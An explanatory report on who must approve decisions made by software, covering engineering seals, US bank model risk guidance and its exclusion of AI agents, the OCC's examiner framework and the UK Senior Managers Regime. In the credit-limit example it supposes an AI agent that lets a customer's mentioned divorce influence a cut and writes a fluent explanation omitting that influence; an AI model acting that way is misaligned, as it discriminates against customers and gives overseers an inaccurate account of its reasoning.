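# Who must sign off when software makes the decision: the rules in banking, medicine, aviation and quality management, and where AI agents fall outside them

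## What a sign-off is, and how to tell whether it covers a decision made by software

A sign-off is an approval that an identified person gives before others rely on a decision, product or system, and that the person must answer for afterwards. Rules in banking, medicine, aviation and manufacturing all require some form of sign-off. Many of those rules are older than the software that now makes or prepares the decisions, so it can take some work to find out whether they apply to it.

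The Iowa Code's *Seal* section (2024) requires every engineering document to carry a date, the signature and seal of the engineer "in responsible charge", and a certification. Under the same chapter, plans, specifications, drawings and reports all count as engineering documents, so the rule covers an engineer's drawings for a road bridge. State and city officials may not approve or file drawings that lack the date, signature, seal or certification. An engineer who breaks the rule has legally committed "fraud and deceit".

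A sign-off regime is a set of rules with four parts: a trigger (the test for whether the rules apply), a qualified signer, a statement that the signer vouches for, and a penalty if the statement is false.

Under the Iowa Administrative Code's *Seal and certificate of responsibility* (2026), an engineer certifies only that the document "was prepared by me or under my direct personal supervision" and that he or she holds a licence. The engineer does not promise that the bridge will stand. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2015) reads more into the stamp, describing it as a signal to clients, regulators and the public that the documents meet exacting standards. The penalty can be mild. In a case that ASCE recounts, an engineer facing a complaint over plans he had signed and sealed settled for a $1,500 fine, and the state board took no further action against his licence.

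### Four questions for every case

Four questions bring out how far a sign-off regime reaches when software is involved:

1. What brings a piece of software under the rules?
2. Who signs?
3. Does the signature cover the system, each decision, or the organisation?
4. Which later changes require a new signature?

For the bridge, the rules apply because drawings are engineering documents. The engineer in responsible charge signs them, and the signature covers the pages or sheets listed in the certification. If the engineer revises the drawings, the revisions need a seal too.

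It is harder to tell whether a decision needs a sign-off when software makes it. Some sign-off rules depend on what the program is, such as whether it meets a legal definition of "model". Others depend on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims for it, so a rule can cover one copy of a program but not an identical copy whose maker describes it differently.

The signer may be a licensed professional or a senior employee, and other people may also have to answer for the decision. In this report, an accountable person is the individual who must answer to a regulator, employer or court for a decision or system, whether or not that person made the decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a program that the Singapore office of the accounting firm PwC built to draft sections of internal reports.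 A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use of the program, while other employees who are experts in the subject check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

What a signature covers probably matters most to the person affected by the decision. If it covers each decision, somebody has at least had the chance to look at the case. If it covers the system, one approval applies to every decision the system will ever make, including decisions about situations nobody considered when it was approved. If it covers the organisation, the signer vouches for the organisation's procedures and may never have looked at the program or any of its decisions.

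### When software starts the decision

A software-initiated decision is one that a program starts without a person having asked for that particular decision. The program then either carries it out or submits it to a person for approval. American lawmakers defined something similar around 2000, when they were settling whether contracts made by computer were valid. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 450.832* defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action", or to respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". The federal definition, at 15 U.S.C. § 7006, is nearly identical. Michigan's version belongs to a uniform act that 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. These laws deal with electronic transactions, and their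 definition leaves out programs that prepare a decision and then wait for a human to approve it, which sign-off rules also have to cover.

The definition doesn't require AI. A shop's software could apply a fixed rule that refunds any unopened item returned within 30 days. Such a program is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so whoever approves it can read the rule and know what it will do.

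An AI agent is harder to approve in that way. It is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as payment systems, databases or email. IMDA finds no consensus on the definition but describes agents similarly, as systems that plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a goal set by a user. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a system as an agent only if the language model controls the workflow, which excludes a simple chatbot that only answers questions.

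A refund shows the differences. Suppose a customer writes to a shop to complain that a £40 kettle is faulty.

At the lowest level, software suggests the refund. An employee opens the complaint, asks the software for a recommendation, reads "refund in full", agrees, and enters the payment. The employee both asked for the decision and made it, so it is not software-initiated.

One level up, software prepares the refund for approval. The program reads the complaint overnight, checks the order, fills in the payment and leaves it in a queue, where a supervisor clicks "approve" in the morning. Nobody on the shop's staff asked the program for a decision about this kettle, and the customer's request for a refund doesn't count as asking here. The supervisor is a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect.

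At the highest level, software pays the refund before anyone at the shop knows about the complaint. A human may still be on the loop, meaning that they watch the system run and have the authority and practical ability to step in. A supervisor with a live view of the payments and a working pause button qualifies, but one who only reads the log on Friday does not, because the payments have already been made.

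There are also finer scales, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) uses five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Approvers differ slightly from the supervisor with the morning queue, because the agent turns to them only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or meets a condition that the user set beforehand. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

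Real systems mix the levels. OpenAI lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent, but advises human oversight of "authorizing large refunds" until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. If the shop sets its threshold at £100, the same agent refunds the kettle by itself and sends the refund for a £900 television to the supervisor. Whether a human approves the agent's decisions therefore depends on the size of the refund. It may also change over time, as the shop comes to trust the agent with larger refunds.

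Approvals can also last longer than the decision that prompted them. IMDA describes a coding agent at the Chinese technology company Tencent that asks for approval before it edits files or runs commands. Permission to edit expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or for the whole project. An engineer who grants permanent permission approves only the first run. As a partial remedy, the program can require fresh approval if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

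### Approval, supervision and liability

A rule can require approval beforehand, require supervision during use, or impose liability afterwards. People often confuse these three, but the shop's refund agent may be subject to any one of them without the others.

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses refunds as an example in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under this guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If the agent breaks consumer law, the business is liable for a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. For supervision, the CMA wants someone "with appropriate experience" to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly, including whether its refund decisions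 reflect the time limits and amounts due. It also wants the business to test the agent before launch and fix any problems found. But it does not ask anyone to sign the test results or to approve a refund before the agent pays it.

The CMA also tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop", but it goes on to describe regular checks on an agent that is already dealing with customers. Such checks don't put a human in the loop in the stricter sense used here. Anyone reading a policy that promises a human in the loop should therefore check whether the human acts before or after the payment.

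A sign-off perhaps matters little for a refund on a £40 kettle, because the business has to pay for its mistakes with or without one. The customer gets the money in the end, and the shop can treat an occasional wrong refund as a cost. Liability works less well where no payment can undo the harm, or where the victim never learns that anything went wrong. A sign-off gives outsiders something to check in advance. An Iowa official can refuse the bridge drawings because the seal is missing, without knowing any engineering. A sign-off also puts one person's licence or job at stake, and that person can refuse to sign.

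An approval's value depends on whether the person actually checks the decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn human review into a formality. IMDA suggests counting how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a very low rate may mean that they are rubber-stamping.

Approval and supervision can conflict when an agent is changed after sign-off. When a refund agent misapplies the returns policy, the CMA advises the business to refine its prompts and workflows quickly. This is sensible supervision, but if somebody had signed off the agent, each fix would raise the question of whether the sign-off still applied. Even if the agent uses a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change once it is in use, its behaviour can change when someone edits its instructions, connects a new tool or lets its stored memory grow. IMDA recommends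 that organisations decide in advance which changes trigger a review, since a change to one agent can spread through the others connected to it.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An operator who runs an ordinary machine according to the manual accepts responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual. A machine that keeps learning in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts itself to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a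 costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented it. Matthias argues that such cases leave a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it does. A footnote considers closing the gap with a sign-off. An expert would verify each diagnosis made by a program that detects lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and would take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this because nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert beside it.

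The usual reply is that institutions can assign responsibility by rule. A shop answers for its refund agent whether or not its owner could have foreseen the mistake, much as employers have long answered for their staff. The reply is stronger when the rule picks someone who accepted the role beforehand, because that person controlled whether the system went into use. Matthias comes close to granting this in another footnote, allowing that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The footnote against expert sign-off defeats the idea of signing each diagnosis, but a pathologist could still approve the diagnostic program once, before it goes to a rural clinic. However, a rule cannot make the blame deserved. If a manager signs for a system in good faith and it then does something nobody could have foreseen, the manager may lose their job under the rule,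 and Matthias would still call that unjust. Philosophers still dispute whether there is a gap at all, as *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* sets out. Matthias ends by asking for a remedy in "moral practice and legislation", and a sign-off regime is one candidate.

### Binding law, guidance and voluntary standards

A rule that assigns responsibility only works if someone has to follow it, and the texts on sign-offs vary widely in how binding they are.

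Iowa's seal requirement is binding law. An engineer who ignores it can face discipline, and a city that approves unsealed drawings also breaks the statute. Guidance is advice from a public body, often about how to comply with a binding law. British consumer law binds the shop with the refund agent, while the CMA's suggestions about who should review the agent's exchanges are advice on how to stay within that law. Singapore's framework is also guidance, as its ministry, MDDI, says in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, but departing from it is not in itself illegal.

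Some documents look like law but are not. The *Model Law* (2023) from NCEES, the American council of engineering and surveying boards, is written like a statute, but it has legal force only in states that have adopted it.

Voluntary standards come from industry or standards bodies, and companies choose whether to follow them. They can become binding over time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the SAE levels of driving automation, an engineering society's scale, as an example of how such a scale can form a basis for both regulation and industry practice. A customer can also write a standard into a contract and then sue a supplier who ignores it, even if no law requires the standard.

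## US bank model risk guidance: rules for models that leave out AI agents

Three federal agencies issue detailed guidance on how to check the models banks use to estimate risk: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A model, roughly speaking, turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a bank would lose if interest rates rose. The agencies rewrote the guidance in April 2026 and left AI agents out of it.

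### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the original guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. By then banks relied on models to approve loans, value securities and decide how much capital to hold, and the financial crisis of 2007–2009 had shown how much damage a widely shared mistake about house prices could do. The OCC had advised banks in 2000 on validation, which means checking that a model performs as it should. But people can still be misled by a valid model if they use it for the wrong purpose, for example if a bank builds a scorecard from the records of salaried customers and then applies it to the self-employed. SR 11-7 therefore dealt with misuse as well as error, and with everyone who handles a model, not only the people who check it.

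Regulators expected developers to state a model's purpose, test it, and document it well enough for an outsider to understand how it worked and what its limits were. Validators then examined the theory behind the model and compared its estimates with actual outcomes. Validators generally should not have built or used the model, and should have no stake in whether it passed. Banks were also to validate material changes and review each model at least once a year. Senior managers wrote the policies, assigned competent staff and acted on the validators' findings. The board of directors set the bank's overall approach, received reports on significant model risk, and had to keep that risk within limits it would tolerate.

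The regulators called this critical review "effective challenge". It required competent reviewers with the right incentives and enough influence to get a model changed. That comes close to a sign-off, since a validator with enough influence can keep a model out of use. But SR 11-7 didn't require a signature, and each bank's own policy determined who approved a model.

The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the OCC's copy of the guidance. The FDIC generally applied it to banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

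### What SR 26-2 changed

The replacement, SR 26-2, dates from 17 April 2026. In the cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), officials cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the revision. The OCC (2026) also presented the revision as part of an effort to "reduce unnecessary burden" on banks.

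The definition of a model is narrower than it was in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, whose text all three agencies share, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex" and also covered mathematical theories. The new text excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

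The guidance also concerns fewer banks, since the agencies expect it to matter most to those with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it uses many complex models or does business that a traditional community bank would not. Even at a large bank, the work required depends on the model's importance, which the agencies judge by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may just list the model and watch for signs that it is becoming important.

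Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider controls such as a cap on its use or closer monitoring. Validators still examine the model's conceptual soundness, compare its output with real outcomes, and monitor it over time. The guidance no longer calls for a yearly review, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models annually.

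The agencies still call for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made, but they now say that good validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This gives a bank more freedom over where it places its validators, and perhaps makes it easier to place them close to the people whose work they check.

The agencies describe it as sound practice to identify which individuals are responsible for each key activity, from developing a model to validating and monitoring it. They don't say what those people must sign or what happens to them if the model fails, whereas British rules make named bank executives personally accountable. The 2026 text assigns no duties to the board of directors or senior management. It mentions approval of a model only once, in a sentence about problems that arise "before and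 after a model is approved for use", and the bank decides who gives that approval.

A change to a model doesn't automatically require a new validation. How often and how extensively the model changes helps determine when validators review it again, and a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis.

The penalty for ignoring the guidance is also weak. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means formal findings of problems that examiners expect a bank to fix. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank therefore faces no criticism merely for skipping validation, but if the untested model then misprices billions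 of dollars of loans, examiners can treat the bank's conduct as unsafe.

### Footnote 3

The guidance excludes AI agents in its third footnote. "Generative AI and agentic AI models are novel and rapidly evolving," the agencies write, and for that reason they "are not within the scope of this guidance". The agencies don't define either term, but generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code, such as the language models behind chatbots. They say other kinds of AI stay in scope, so the guidance still covers a machine-learning program that only estimates the chance that a borrower will default.

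Under the footnote's next sentence, the bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide" its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the document doesn't cover. So each bank has to decide for itself how to control its agents. One bank could follow the footnote by putting its agents through the same validation as its credit models, and another by treating them as ordinary office software and letting the IT department approve them.

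The same sentence excludes fixed rules and simple spreadsheets because they are simple, and agents because they are new. As a result, the guidance leaves out both the programs that are easiest to understand and those that are hardest.

### A credit limit cut by three different programs

Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets reviews its credit card accounts overnight. One customer has a $10,000 limit and has never missed a payment, but she has been borrowing heavily on other cards. By morning the bank has cut her limit to $4,000. Nobody asked for a decision about her, so this is a software-initiated decision, and three quite different programs could have made it.

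(a) **A statistical scorecard** awards points for facts such as the customer's other debts and the length of her credit history, and converts the total into a probability of default. Hers has risen from 2% to 7%, and the bank's policy is to cut limits when the figure passes 5%. Because the scorecard uses statistics to turn data into an estimate, SR 26-2 covers it. The bank should have people responsible for developing, validating and monitoring the scorecard. A validator can check whether about seven in every hundred customers with a 7% estimate default. But the validator vouches for the scorecard as a whole, and nobody has to review this customer's case.

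(b) **A fixed if-then rule.** The program cuts the limit to $4,000 if the customer owes more than $20,000 on other cards. If a manager just picked a round number, the rule isn't based on statistical theory and SR 26-2 does not cover it. The answer is less clear if analysts chose $20,000 because past defaults rose sharply above that level. The rule's design would then be based on statistics, so the exclusion for deterministic software might not apply. The bank could still argue that the rule isn't a model because it produces a new limit, not an estimate. Two identical rules could therefore be treated differently depending on how someone chose the number.

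(c) **An AI agent calls the scorecard.** The agent picks the account, fetches a credit report and runs the scorecard, which returns 7%. It also reads the customer's recent messages to the bank, one of which mentions her divorce. It then chooses $4,000 and changes the limit in the account system. SR 26-2 still covers the scorecard, which somebody has validated. It doesn't cover the agent's choice of what to read, its choice of $4,000 or its power to change the account, so the guidance doesn't require anyone to validate how the agent got from 7% to $4,000.

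The agent may also affect the part that the guidance does cover. A scorecard built for staff who enter checked figures could give poor estimates if an agent instead enters figures from a customer's messages. The bank could treat this as an extension of the scorecard's use and analyse it again, as the agencies suggest for models in general.

The main federal lending laws apply to the customer in the same way whichever program cut her limit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, sex, age and marital status. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a bank that cuts one customer's limit in these circumstances must notify her within 30 days. It must also give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Because the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied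 the report and tell the customer that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

These laws are harder to satisfy with the agent. For the scorecard, the bank can list the factors that lowered the customer's score the most, and for the fixed rule it can state the rule. An agent can write a fluent explanation that leaves out what influenced it. If the divorce played a part, the bank may have discriminated by marital status without any employee knowing it. Yet none of these laws requires a person to approve the cut beforehand. They entitle the customer to reasons, and to bring a claim against the bank if it broke the law.

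Protection against unintended discrimination has also become less certain. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a policy that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others without good justification. The theory suits software because a customer doesn't have to prove intent. Three federal agencies have begun to retreat from it, while Illinois has written it into state law, according to Ncontracts' *September 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026). In April the OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin for examiners on credit scoring models, along with an appendix on compliance.

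### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as guidance for bank examiners. It is mainly about generative and agentic systems, the subject that footnote 3 had set aside. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from a presidential order and uses it for the technologies that American law already called artificial intelligence, together with their future promise. This differs from the usual meaning of "superintelligence", which is AI far more capable than humans.

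The framework's approach to risk is nearly the reverse of that in SR 26-2, which depends on what a program is. Under the framework, a bank may classify a program by the potential consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which is roughly how much power to decide and act the bank has handed over. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

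Under this approach, the fixed rule in the credit-limit example could rank above the scorecard, because the rule lowers limits by itself, while a scorecard may only produce a number for an employee. SR 26-2 instead places the scorecard above the rule.

The OCC gives an illustrative method for sorting programs into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank may weigh, including whether the decision is reversible, its effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the program's permissions. An agent that can cut limits across a million accounts would presumably be in a higher tier than one that can only flag accounts for staff.

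The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". Some components appear under two pillars. The last column of the table lists questions an examiner might ask about the credit-limit agent.

| Pillar | Components | A possible question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can it only lower limits, or can it also close accounts? |
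| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How many customers could one bad night affect? |
| Control | Human controls (in or on the loop); cybersecurity; data governance; privacy; compliance; model risk management | Why can it read customers' messages? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls (in or on the loop); performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for it? |
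| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can staff stop it and restore the old limits? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can an auditor reconstruct one customer's case? |

The component on human controls comes closest to a sign-off for each decision. A bank may choose between approval beforehand (a human in the loop) and monitoring (a human on the loop) based on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the action can be reversed, and the volume of decisions. For example, if the agent changes 10,000 limits a night, reviewing each one for two minutes would take more than 300 hours. The bank might instead send only the largest cuts to a person and have somebody monitor the rest.

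Morrison Foerster reports that, under the framework, the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and "use-case owners", and a bank may give someone authority to approve a system at important stages. This restores some of what the guidance lost between 2011 and 2026, including a role for the board. The framework also covers changes after deployment more directly than SR 26-2 does. A bank may document an agent's permitted actions and assess its risks before deployment, and do both again after a material change. Validation may need to allow for systems that give different answers to the same input, or that an outside supplier keeps updating.

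Banks need not use the framework, even to assess themselves, and it does not create an enforceable standard, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains. A bank's lawyers will probably still read it closely because it shows what examiners may ask about, and Morrison Foerster recommends it to clients for much the same reason. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

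The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content. It does not name that person in the footnote, although a senior official, James M. Gallagher, signed the bulletin.

### The state playbook and the missing request for information

State regulators had moved first. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the framework sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, but the OCC supervises many of the very largest, which have national charters.

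The state regulators' AI exam playbook covers generative AI, which federal model guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). A state examiner could ask a state-chartered bank systematic questions about a chatbot that SR 26-2 doesn't cover. The states wrote the playbook to help examiners inspect a bank's controls, and it doesn't set rules on who must approve an agent.

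In April the OCC announced that the three federal agencies would issue a public request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request between late April and early June, and later news coverage gives no sign of one. The OCC plans to revise its November framework in response to feedback, but that framework is only for its own examiners.

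### Sensible restraint, or a gap?

One defence of footnote 3 is that detailed guidance would soon be out of date. Stanley's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) reports that regulators have signalled this, but adds that banks still have to face the risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in a speech that supervisory guidance "should not be a barrier" to new tools (quoted in Tandem, *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). She also favours lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026).

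Leaving agents out of the guidance can also be defended on technical grounds. Validators compare a model's estimates with what happened. They can check a predicted 7% chance of default this way, but an agent's decision to cut a customer's credit limit to $4,000 is harder to check. If the customer repays everything, the cut may have been a mistake, or it may have kept her from borrowing more than she could repay. A bank that applied the old procedure to agents could produce a long validation report and still know little about how they behave.

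Despite the exclusion, examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Harker argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

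Critics say the guidance leaves bankers to work out the difficult part by themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint about agentic AI in particular. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage is less alarming than it looks, because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The insurance gaps are perhaps more serious for a bank deciding whether to let an agent act alone.

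The critics have a stronger argument when they point to other changes that have narrowed supervision. In August the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look, as Sanneh reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). An agent that wrongly cut the limits of 500 customers would barely affect the finances of a $200 billion bank, so an examiner might struggle to treat it as a material risk unless the bank had also broken a lending law. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for supervisors to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, as Pape reported in *AGs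 warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

Including AI agents in SR 26-2, instead of excluding them in footnote 3, would not have required anyone to sign off on them, since the guidance doesn't require sign-off even for a scorecard. But it would have given banks a common starting point, and large banks have built whole departments around guidance of this kind.

The case for restraint seems sound for validation methods, which have to change with the technology, but weaker for governance. A bank can keep a list of its agents, name an executive who answers for each one, and decide who may approve changes, however the technology develops. The OCC set out most of these steps within seven months of declaring the technology too new for its model guidance, but only as suggestions. An examiner who finds an agent cutting credit limits with no named owner can ask the bank why,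 but cannot criticise it merely for departing from SR 26-2 or the November framework.

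## The UK Senior Managers Regime: a named person who answers for the decision, whatever made it

British regulators start with the people who run a firm, whereas American bank examiners start with whether a program is a model. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), a named senior manager is responsible for each main area of a financial firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager did too little to prevent it, the regulator can punish the manager as well as the firm. This applies whether an employee, a spreadsheet or an AI agent made the decision.

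Parliament created the regime after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Few senior bankers had faced a personal penalty, partly because it was hard to show who had been responsible for what. The regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other regulated financial firms since 2019.

### How the regime works

The firm first divides responsibility for its business among its senior managers. At a bank, the head of retail banking might answer for savings accounts and the chief operating officer for computer systems. Each manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, a formal document that sets out what they answer for.

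The firm then asks a regulator to approve each person for the role. Banks answer to both the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

After a breach, the regulator identifies the manager who was responsible for the activity. It can act against a manager who failed to take "reasonable steps", meaning the steps a competent person in the same job would have taken at the time. The regulator must prove the failure, and may then fine the manager, censure them publicly or ban them from senior jobs in finance.

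A case about ordinary software shows how this can work. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not get into their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not obtained enough assurance that the company running the platform, a sister company of TSB, was ready. A manager whose bank rents an AI model from another company could face a similar finding.

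The regulator approves a senior manager in advance, based on the person's fitness for the role, but the regime doesn't require anyone to sign off software. The firm has to revise the manager's Statement of Responsibilities if their duties change significantly, but it can replace every program in the department without seeking fresh approval for the manager. A bank may have its own procedure for approving an agent before launch, and a sensible manager will want one because it helps show that they took reasonable steps.

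### Why the regime covers agents without mentioning them

A firm needs a regulator's permission for certain activities, such as taking deposits or giving investment advice. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA, notes that the regulator can police such activities whether the firm is a bank, an insurer, a technology company or "even a dentist". Regulation therefore depends on the activity. If a bank's AI agent opens a savings account for a customer, the bank has opened it, and the manager responsible for savings is accountable.

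In November 2026, the FCA confirmed that firms' obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that, in the FCA's view, a breach is not excused even if the firm cannot explain how its software reached the decision.

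The same trigger leaves a gap outside regulated firms. A general-purpose chatbot may influence which savings account someone chooses without carrying out a regulated activity, in which case no senior manager answers for its suggestions. In research for the review, about 26% of consumers trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that formal routes to compensation would not apply. Mills recommended that the FCA review this boundary within three to six months.

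### A senior manager for model risk

Some banks also need a senior manager who answers for how they check their models. The PRA's SS1/23, a supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Each should give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework. That responsibility includes setting policies, providing for independent validation and acting promptly when validators find a fault.

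The PRA defines a model more broadly than the American agencies do. Both the input and the output can be qualitative, so a language model that turns a customer's message into a recommendation could count, whereas SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 among the rules that already apply to AI, but the statement sets expectations and is not itself a binding rule. The manager for model risk answers for the bank's procedures as a whole, so the head of retail banking still has to answer for what an agent does to savers.

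### The Mills Review's five modes

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then an official at the regulator, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. He received 140 written submissions and published his review in July 2026. No firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, but many were working out how to keep complying as they automated more.

Mills borrows a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues. In his version, the approver authorises key steps before they take effect, so is a human in the loop. The observer is closer to a human on the loop. The table applies the five levels to a bank's savings service.

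| Mode | What happens to a customer's savings | How well the regime works, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An employee asks the AI to summarise an account's terms | Effectively |
| Collaborator | The employee and the AI compare accounts together | Effectively |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a transfer and the employee decides | Effectively, though the employee may need to challenge the AI |
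| Approver | The AI prepares a transfer and the employee authorises it | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | The AI moves money within set limits and the employee monitors it | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and human control is hard to prove |

In all five modes, a manager's name is still on the document, but in the last two that manager may be unable to control the system or to show that anybody did. Mills also sees a risk that the regulator will struggle to identify who was responsible in practice. He thinks better tools for checking models and less opaque future models could ease the problem.

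The boundary between consultant and approver is probably less sharp than it appears in the table. An employee who accepts 300 recommendations a day exercises hardly any more judgment than a colleague who clicks "approve" 300 times. Mills himself warns that overwork and automation bias can weaken oversight.

Mills's third recommendation is the most relevant to accountability. He wants the FCA to track how far firms move towards the approver and observer modes, and to explain how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. Firms should keep testing a system after launch, detect when it goes outside its limits, and respond to what they find. Mills argues that one-time validation does not always work well for models that drift or behave unexpectedly.

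He also recommends a framework for consumers' agents that would set out how they are authorised and identified and who is liable for them. A customer would give the agent a limited mandate, which the customer could revoke. All of this is advice to the FCA's board. The FCA has said it is building the review's recommendations into its current work, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing republished as LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

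### A savings agent and an overnight update

Suppose a British bank offers to move customers' spare cash to whichever of its accounts pays best. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts, so such a service could do a lot of good. Each customer sets limits in advance, such as keeping £1,000 instantly available. An agent running on an outside supplier's language model makes the transfers, and staff monitor them without approving each one.

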